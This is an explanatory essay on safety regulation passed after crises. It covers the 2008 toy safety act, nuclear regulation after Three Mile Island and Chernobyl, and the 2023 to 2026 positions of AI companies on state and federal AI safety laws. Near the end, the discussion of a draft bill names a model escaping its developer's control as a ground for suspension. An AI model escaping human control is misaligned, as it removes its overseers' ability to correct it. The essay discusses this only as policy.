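Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in the summer of 2008, by 424 votes to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate. The act cut the permitted lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90 and set limits for lead in the other parts of children's products. Manufacturers had to have an accredited laboratory test anything intended for children of 12 or under.

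A test costs about the same however many toys a company makes. If testing one design cost $1,000 (an invented figure), a company that made 100,000 of them would pay a cent per toy, and a woodworker who made 100 would pay $10. The act also covered clothes, books and children's motorbikes. Libraries wondered whether they could still lend old picture books, and makers of handmade toys formed an alliance to campaign for relief.

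The act let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, was satisfied that managers could not influence the results. In 2009 the commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories. Mattel, whose recalls had done most to bring about the law, could then test in-house, while small competitors with clean records had to pay outside laboratories. Mattel's laboratories were experienced, and the safeguards may have worked, but the arrangement closely resembles the product standards that Salop and Scheffman described as burdening rivals.

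The commission postponed many of the testing requirements, and in 2011 Congress amended the act almost unanimously. Makers with yearly sales of $1 million or less could register to skip some outside tests on small batches, but not the test for lead paint. Ordinary books no longer needed testing for lead.

Toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 financial year to 34 in 2011, and those involving lead fell from 19 to 4. The tests for lead paint were in force for most of that time, so the act may have contributed to the decline. But large retailers and manufacturers had also tightened their own checks after 2007, and the figures don't show how much of the decline was due to each.

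### Are laws written in a crisis bad laws?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has long criticised hasty laws like the toy act, though she writes about finance. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) summarises her argument that after a crisis, legislators feel they must act before they know what caused it. Romano adds in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that they therefore adopt ready-made proposals and leave the details to agencies. Repealing a law is harder than passing one in a panic, so each crisis adds another layer of regulation, a pattern she calls a one-way ratchet. Her best-known example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. She argued that the research available at the time did not support its main rules on corporate governance. She proposes sunset clauses,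 under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, so that they must reconsider it once they know more.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, agrees about the timing. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* he traces the pattern of securities reform after crashes back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. But he thinks that without crashes reform would not happen at all. A bank that stands to lose millions from a rule will hire lobbyists, while each investor the rule protects would gain too little to organise. A crash briefly makes investors angry enough to press for reform. Their attention then fades, the industry resumes lobbying the regulators, and enforcement weakens until the next crash. A sunset clause would bring the law up for renewal when only the industry was still paying attention.

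Romano and Coffee differ mainly over what legislators do when there has been no disaster. If legislators would study the evidence and pass a sensible law, rushing one through after a disaster does harm. If lobbyists would block any bill, the choice is between a flawed law and none. The drug bill that stalled before the sulfanilamide deaths supports Coffee, as does the offshore standard that stayed voluntary until the blowout. The 1962 drug law partly supports both. Kefauver's bill needed a disaster to pass, as Coffee would expect, but its main requirement, proof that drugs work, had little to do with what had gone wrong with thalidomide, which fits Romano's view.

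The record since then does not look much like a one-way ratchet. Congress corrected the toy act within three years without any sunset clause, and the offshore rules have been both tightened and loosened. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law to follow the 2008 financial crisis, applied its strictest supervision to banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion for most purposes in 2018, and Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion, failed in 2023. This sequence is close to the cycle Coffee describes. Drug approval fits Romano's ratchet better, though companies that have adapted to the approval rules have little reason to want them repealed.

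Sunset clauses have had mixed results. The drug makers' fees come up for renewal every five years, and Congress has always renewed them, partly because slower reviews would hurt both companies and patients. The chemical-security programme lapsed in 2023 after one senator objected, so an expiry date does not guarantee that anybody reconsiders a rule's merits.

*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) rejects Romano and Coffee's shared premise that financial laws depend on crises. It argues that many kinds of events prompt these laws, and that a law usually passes because one determined legislator assembles a temporary coalition for it. If that is right, a company that wants a modest rule needs to find such a legislator but need not wait for a disaster.

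Romano's point about ready-made proposals is also a reason for companies to help write rules early, even if they expect Congress to ignore the rules until something goes wrong. Regulators in a hurry use what already exists, and after the blowout they required oil companies to follow a standard the industry had written for itself.

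## Why did early regulation not protect nuclear power?

Early regulation should have protected nuclear power better than any other industry. No American company could run a reactor without a federal licence, and from 1957 a federal scheme guaranteed the public some compensation after an accident. But after a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, regulators imposed costly new requirements on every plant, and no utility ordered another reactor for almost thirty years.

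Orders had collapsed several years before the accident as reactors became too expensive, so the accident explains only part of the industry's decline. But the early rules had faults too. For two decades the agency that enforced them was also supposed to promote nuclear power, and it paid too little attention to the kind of operator error that led to the meltdown.

### One agency to promote and regulate

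The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging and licensing them. Companies also wanted protection from lawsuits. A 1957 AEC study estimated that a severe accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage, but private insurers would cover only $60 million. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and limited liability for any one accident to the combined $560 million. Like the airlines in 1926, nuclear companies got early regulation together with a large public subsidy.

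The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which damaged its credibility. In the mid-1960s its staff updated the 1957 study and found that an accident might kill as many as 45,000 people, but the agency did not release the results until 1973. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts testified that they doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975, and another agency, soon part of the Energy Department, took over research and promotion.

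Most of the AEC's regulators moved to the NRC. President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded in 1979 that the AEC's old promotional attitude still influenced how the regulators worked.

### A valve that had stuck before

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps feeding the cooling system of one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island stopped. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted.

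Little radiation escaped from the Pennsylvania reactor because it stood inside a thick containment building of the kind American regulators required. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable building, and its fallout left 3,110 square kilometres so contaminated that people had to leave, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016). Early regulation therefore limited the physical harm in Pennsylvania, but it did not prevent fear, and about 140,000 people left the area for several days.

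The same type of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues that other plants needed new instructions, but nobody sent them. The NRC had many rules about equipment, but no effective system for making sure that operators learned about near-accidents at other plants.

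### What the accident cost other utilities

General Public Utilities, which owned Three Mile Island, cut its dividend and warned in May 1979 that it might go bankrupt without government help. The clean-up cost nearly $1 billion. The NRC kept the plant's undamaged reactor shut until 1985.

Other utilities' shares fell too. According to Aktar's *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* (2005), Hill and Schneeweis (1983) compared 34 listed utilities that had nuclear plants with 30 that did not, and found the largest losses among those most exposed to nuclear power. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) followed 83 utilities for five weeks.

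| Utilities | Average loss after five weeks |
|---|---|
| All 83 | 4.0% |
| At least 20% of capacity nuclear | 6.6% |
| Running Babcock & Wilcox reactors | 6.9% |

Investors therefore distinguished between utilities, but only roughly. According to *Investigation into the risk perceptions of investors in the securities of nuclear-dependent*, the NRC had ordered five working plants to shut two weeks before the accident while it re-examined their safety, so some investors may already have been nervous.

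The losses may not have lasted. *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1983) compared 17 utilities that ran their own reactors with 28 that had no nuclear plants, over 60 weeks on either side of the accident. It found a negligible effect on both groups. Weekly swings in share prices roughly doubled in both groups, so rising interest rates may have been as much to blame as Three Mile Island. The two results are compatible if shares fell for a few weeks and then recovered, as chemical shares did after Bhopal.

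Lenders also became more wary. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, found that investors demanded a higher return on the bonds of all electric utilities, and a much higher return from utilities with reactors. This mattered more than a temporary fall in share prices, because a utility borrows heavily for years before a new reactor earns anything.

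### Orders had already collapsed

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and only 13 in the next four years. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. The oil crisis had slowed growth in electricity demand, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Koomey (2013), in *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, concludes that it was not. He and Nathan Hultman point out that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

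Construction costs were also rising before the 1979 accident. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that, among plants finished before the accident, costs after inflation and excluding interest nearly tripled between reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972. The 51 reactors that were under construction in March 1979 and opened later had a median cost about 2.8 times that of the earlier plants, and they took more than twice as long to build. Some of that increase would have happened without the accident, since costs were already climbing steeply.

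Safety rules account for only part of the rise in nuclear construction costs. In 2020 a team at MIT led by Philip Eash-Gates found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation. The two reactors that Georgia Power and its partners finished at the Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, up from an original estimate of $14 billion. Their design was new to American builders, and its supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction.

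The Three Mile Island accident still hurt companies that had no accident of their own, such as the owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island. After 1979 the NRC required workable plans for evacuating the area around each plant. Suffolk County decided that a safe evacuation of Long Island was impossible and refused to take part. The utility had spent about $6 billion on Shoreham, but it agreed in 1989 to close the plant before it ever sold power commercially. More generally, *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not.

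### An institute with a regulator behind it

Within nine months of the accident, the utilities that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it worked. Every year or two, a team that included engineers from other utilities spent about two weeks at a plant, watching people work and comparing their methods with the best practice elsewhere. INPO also collected reports of small failures and sent the lessons to every plant, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse.

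INPO kept its inspection reports confidential so that staff would speak freely, but once a year it gathered the chief executives and showed them how each plant had scored. An executive whose plant came last had to sit among people who knew that his mistakes could close their own plants. Bad scores could also cost money. In 1980 the utilities set up a mutual insurer to pay for replacement electricity after an accident. It required members to belong to INPO and considered the scores when setting premiums. But insurance can make companies careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), which proposes a specialised insurer for AI developers, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's checks outweigh that carelessness.

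Embarrassment and premiums did not always work. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then told the company's directors that its senior managers were at fault, and within a year the chief executive had left. INPO could threaten a stubborn member because the NRC, which Rees called the "gorilla in the closet", could close its plant, whereas the association behind Responsible Care had no such agency to call on.

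INPO's members were also unusually easy to organize. Only about 55 utilities had reactors, and most had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by sharing what they knew. A chemical company that explained its processes to a competitor might have given away its main advantage.

Plants ran much better afterwards. The typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980, and less than once a year by the late 1990s. Plants produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same years, so the improvement cannot all be credited to INPO. Most of the gain in output also came in the 1990s, when electricity markets opened to competition and specialist companies began buying reactors. The fall in shutdowns is better evidence that INPO helped, because much of it came in the 1980s. Even with both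 bodies inspecting, acid ate a hole the size of a football into the top of the Davis-Besse reactor before workers found it in 2002.

INPO also helped the industry avoid some new rules. In 1985 the NRC chose not to write detailed training requirements and relied largely on INPO to accredit each plant's courses. Most existing reactors stayed open for decades. But even with better management, utilities would not order new ones while coal and gas plants were cheaper.

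### Chernobyl and the competitors

American rules could not prevent the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union. Italians voted in a 1987 referendum to abandon nuclear power, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that public approval has never recovered in many places.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied 34 countries that had ever built a nuclear plant. In the 15 that were democracies in 1985, growth in the number of working reactors slowed after Chernobyl by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year per country, depending on the statistical model. In the others, it slowed by at most 0.3. Makarin, Qian and Wang estimate that without the slowdown the world would have 389 more reactors (a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout*, 2024), and that the extra air pollution from burning fossil fuels has caused the loss of 318 million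 years of life.

One explanation is that competitors, as well as frightened voters, turned politicians against nuclear power. Donations from fossil-fuel companies to members of Congress rose after Chernobyl. Before the accident, members who received more of this money were no less likely than others to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards they were less likely to do so, almost entirely in close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but not about other safety issues. The American result is less convincing than the British one because donors may have chosen politicians who were already changing their minds. If this explanation is right, an accident gives competing industries a chance to raise a rival's costs when the public will support them.

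The estimate of 389 missing reactors is probably too high because the study counts reactors when they start operating. An American reactor took a decade or more to build, so the number opening in the late 1980s depended on orders from the early 1970s. The same delay explains why the number of American reactors kept growing after Three Mile Island. American orders collapsed in 1975, so Chernobyl cannot have been the cause, though it may have discouraged utilities from ordering again. It clearly changed policy in Italy.

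A good record with the regulator seems to have given utilities some protection. Aktar studied share prices after both accidents and found heavier losses among utilities already in trouble with the NRC and among those with reactors near large populations. But the utilities in trouble with the NRC included some in disputes over who should pay for their plants, so investors may have been worried about money rather than safety.

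### The NRC in 2025 and 2026

The share of Americans who favour nuclear power fell from 62 per cent in 2010, the year before the Fukushima accident in Japan, to 44 per cent in 2016, then rose back to 61 per cent by 2025. In 2024 Constellation, which now owns the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, agreed to reopen it to supply electricity for Microsoft's data centres.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. He wants the country to have 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times what it has now. In June he dismissed an NRC commissioner, and in January 2026 he made Ho Nieh the agency's chair. Nieh insists that the agency remains independent, but according to *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026), he also thinks growing demand for power requires faster licensing.

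Some of the changes address delay, which had long been a fair complaint. A rule finalised in October 2026 is meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). It does not change the safety standards. The NRC has also proposed a much larger overhaul of licensing. Its officials think this could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). In July Nieh told Power Magazine that he hoped to give the commissioners a final version around the end of the year.

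Other changes reduce the checks themselves. In February 2026 NRC staff proposed cutting the hours that inspectors spend directly on plant safety by 38 per cent and on security by about half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). In November the agency narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts to new designs and significant safety questions, according to its announcement in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). It also wants to drop a 50-year-old principle that plants should keep radiation exposure as low as they reasonably can, even when it is already below the legal limit, as ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reports. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says that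 a separate security proposal would make plants more vulnerable to terrorists.

A rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026 partly revives the arrangement that Congress ended in 1974, in which one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A company applying for a commercial licence can now rely on an earlier approval of its demonstration reactor by the Energy Department or the Department of War. The NRC still makes the final decision, but the Energy Department also promotes nuclear power, so sceptics are less likely to trust its judgement of a design's safety.

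The NRC took 71 serious enforcement actions in 2025, barely fewer than the 73 it took in 2024, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. But the 2025 count includes only the first months of the new policy, and many of the changes are still proposals. A utility that saves money under these changes also relies on every other utility to be careful with less inspection.

### What an early rule has to do

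The AEC's double role as promoter and regulator cannot be the whole explanation, because the FAA also had a duty to promote its industry until 1996, and American aviation prospered. Passengers had no good alternative to flying if they wanted to cross the country quickly. Electricity is the same whether it comes from coal or a reactor, so utilities could stop ordering reactors without their customers noticing. Air accidents were also frequent enough for the public to see the rate fall, while people judged reactors largely by three disasters. Early regulation is therefore likely to protect an industry better when customers have no good substitute for its product and can see that it is becoming safer.

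An industry with rare accidents depends more than others on the public believing its regulator. After Three Mile Island, officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could truthfully say that little radiation had escaped, but the agency's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had kept an alarming study from the public. To be believed after an accident, a regulator must already be independent of the industry's promoters and in the habit of publishing bad news.

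To protect an industry, rules must also cover how people work, and someone must be able to punish the worst firm. In the 1960s, the utilities could have done almost everything INPO did in the 1980s, from sharing reports of small failures to grading each chief executive's plants in front of other chief executives. They had many rules but did not yet see one another's mistakes as their own problem.

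Predictable rules also matter, especially for a plant that takes ten years to build. Makarin and colleagues note that regulators have often added requirements during construction, after the plant's owner had borrowed the money. A utility can plan for a strict standard, but not for one that changes after it has poured the concrete. A regulator that learns early from small failures has less need to change its standards hastily after a large one.

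## Which safety rules have AI developers supported and opposed?

Nuclear reactors need a federal licence, but no federal law requires AI developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has supported binding rules the most. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the first strong state bill. Several companies have also asked for a national law that would override state laws.

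| Date | Position | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three others make safety promises to the White House | Self-regulation until a law arrives |
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose California's SB 1047 | Resisting |
| August 2024 | Anthropic tells the governor that the amended SB 1047 is probably worth having | Hesitant early acceptance |
| March 2025 | OpenAI offers voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state laws | Forestalling, tied to federal preemption |
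| September 2025 | Anthropic endorses California's SB 53 | Early acceptance |
| September 2026 | OpenAI supports talks on a bill in the Senate Commerce Committee | Early acceptance, probably tied to federal preemption |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump | Forestalling, at least in effect |
| October 2026 | A leaked draft reveals the federal bill that Anthropic wants | Early acceptance, tied to federal preemption |

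The last three positions count as early only if the security incidents of summer 2026 fell short of a disaster.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration in July 2023, and nine more signed later. The promises included testing models for dangers, protecting unreleased model weights from theft and publishing a report on each major release. There were no penalties for breaking them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied the promises only to models more powerful than any already released. It presented them as a temporary measure that the companies intended to last until regulations on the same issues took effect, and it stated that managing AI's risks would require new laws.

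*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no tests and looked for public evidence that each company had passed them by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon and Meta 67 each, and Apple 13. A company got no credit for keeping a promise if it didn't disclose that it had. This probably explains some of the zeros for protecting model weights, since few companies want to reveal their security measures to potential thieves.

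Companies were best at keeping promises that cost little or helped sales. All 16 reported what their models could do. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures, but half of the 16 had no models that made either, so they had nothing to label. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government, by letting a federal institute test their models.

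The companies that signed the White House promises in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, and those that signed that September scored 45. The researchers suspect that the first group's practices already matched the promises, a problem that also arose with the EPA's 33/50 programme. The scores therefore don't show how much the promises changed the companies' behaviour, and the White House set up no way of checking.

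### California's first attempt

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor that August to oppose it. He argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for the most capable models. Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked a Senate committee for a federal agency to license such models. Licensing would have been stricter than the state bill, but no federal bill of that kind was close to passing. Google and Meta also opposed the state bill. Meta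 gives away the weights of some models and feared liability for what other people did with them.

Anthropic first asked for changes to California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. It objected to letting the state punish a company before any harm had occurred and to creating a new agency. Legislators removed the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said that California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

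Anthropic's position is difficult to classify because it helped to weaken the bill and then gave it lukewarm support. But the version it supported was still a binding rule with large penalties, and xAI was the only one of its main competitors willing to accept it.

### The laws that passed

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies that train models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations must publish basic safety information about new models and protect employees who report dangers. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing the law.

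New York's RAISE Act changed more on its way to becoming law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on training. According to *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025), it mainly required them to publish a safety plan and to take "appropriate" precautions against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027 and, unlike SB 53, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

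| Bill or law | Whom it covers | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Developers spending at least $100 million on training | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 (in force) | Full duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million per violation |
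| RAISE Act as it takes effect in 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first two penalties are the same. For one that cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. That $1 million maximum is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company with full duties under SB 53, and far less for the largest.

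Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said the law would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and that without a law, competition might tempt them to do less. Chemical makers had supported a federal security law for much the same reason. SB 53 exempts small developers from its heavier duties, so a large company could not easily use it to drive out newcomers, as critics accuse the big meat packers of doing with the 1906 inspection law. SB 53 could still burden a large competitor that had been less careful.

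OpenAI did not endorse SB 53, but it fought the bill less openly than it had fought SB 1047. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to count a developer as complying with California's rules if it had joined a federal testing agreement or the European Union's code of practice for AI. This would have left developers under some oversight but made a separate California standard nearly redundant. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it and said they wanted a federal law. By then the act's terms closely matched a law they already had to obey in California, so their approval is little evidence of what they would accept from a stricter state.

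Salib, a law professor, criticised opponents of state AI safety bills for rejecting them in the hope of a better federal law. He pointed out that SB 1047 and RAISE let companies choose their own precautions, and that nearly every objection to them, such as vague terms or understaffed regulators, would apply to any law. In his view, waiting made sense only if Congress was likely to pass a better law, and in June 2025 he saw no prospect of that. By December 2026 Congress had still not passed one. Salib was answering scholars, but his argument also applies to OpenAI's case against SB 1047.

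### Asking Congress to override the states

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google both urged the White House to support overriding state laws on frontier models. OpenAI suggested giving companies relief from state rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. If Congress had agreed, voluntary promises would have replaced binding state laws, and there would have been no binding federal law.

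In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in the *New York Times* as too blunt. He proposed a national law requiring developers to publish their safety plans, which could then replace state laws on the subject. Anthropic would accept federal preemption, but only after Congress had passed its own rule. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban from the bill.

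In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies that oppose the state laws still need Congress or the courts to block them. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

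Political spending follows the same division. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman and his wife gave their own money, so their donations do not formally represent OpenAI's position, though few people would separate the two entirely. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates friendly to the industry, and by February 2026 planned to spend $65 million. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

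Donations are better evidence of what a company wants than general calls for regulation, because they cost money and favour particular candidates. Meta's spending suggests that it opposes regulation and Anthropic's that it is willing to accept it, though Anthropic gave much less than the other side spent.

### September 2026

After a summer of incidents, Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for more government oversight of AI, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

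The executives agreed much less about which bill to pass. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, insists that federal standards must address what he calls a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI had wanted the same thing since 2025, so in supporting the talks it probably also supported overriding the states.

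After a White House lunch that Trump held for technology executives on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which has no legal force. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that relies on internal controls and independent audits. When asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump said it was because "they're outstanding people".

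The 2023 document said that AI would require new laws. The 2026 one said only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn its steps into laws or regulations, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation.

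That same day Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill without a vote, which any senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident threatened national security. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much power. He said he was working on another bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

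Speaker Mike Johnson promised no legislation after the lunch, and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. Most of the leading American developers had signed the statement, and broad participation was what mattered most in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments on forestalling regulation. But the statement probably didn't defeat Warner's bill, since Johnson had deferred to the White House two weeks earlier and Cruz gave other reasons for objecting.

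The companies may not all have signed for the same reason. Anthropic was asking for a binding law at the time and may have thought the accord better than nothing. Meta had spent the previous year supporting candidates who favour light regulation, and the accord was close to ideal for a company with that aim.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and told Politico that it put into legislative language proposals the company had been promoting to legislators since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

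Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other official could suspend a model. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic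 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that both bills would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But FRONTIER sets standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would then compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Boeing's certification of its own 737 MAX had a similar weakness.

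Blocking a dangerous model would also be difficult. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order would harm the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so he thought it might leave the public less protected than existing law does.

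The word "imminent" adds another obstacle. A test before release can show that a model is able to help someone make a biological weapon, but it can rarely show that anyone is about to do so. A department required to prove imminent harm might have to wait until people were already using the model dangerously.

The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could make the rules stricter. The 2006 chemical-security law also limited what officials could demand, but AI models change faster than chemical plants. Hashim praised some parts, including provisions on company security and on AI systems that do AI research, which were stronger than FRONTIER's.

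Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that legislators had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything it wanted. He said Anthropic's position since 2024 had been that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard. He added that some members of Congress would not vote for a law that left the states unconstrained, so any realistic proposal had to address federal preemption. He conceded that this part of the draft needed rewriting, and said the new version would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

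Cimino defended the role of the courts. He argued that the government should be able to act quickly in an emergency, as it can with dangerous workplaces, but that the power to stop a model was large enough to need a safeguard against abuse. He agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, which the draft had copied from California law.

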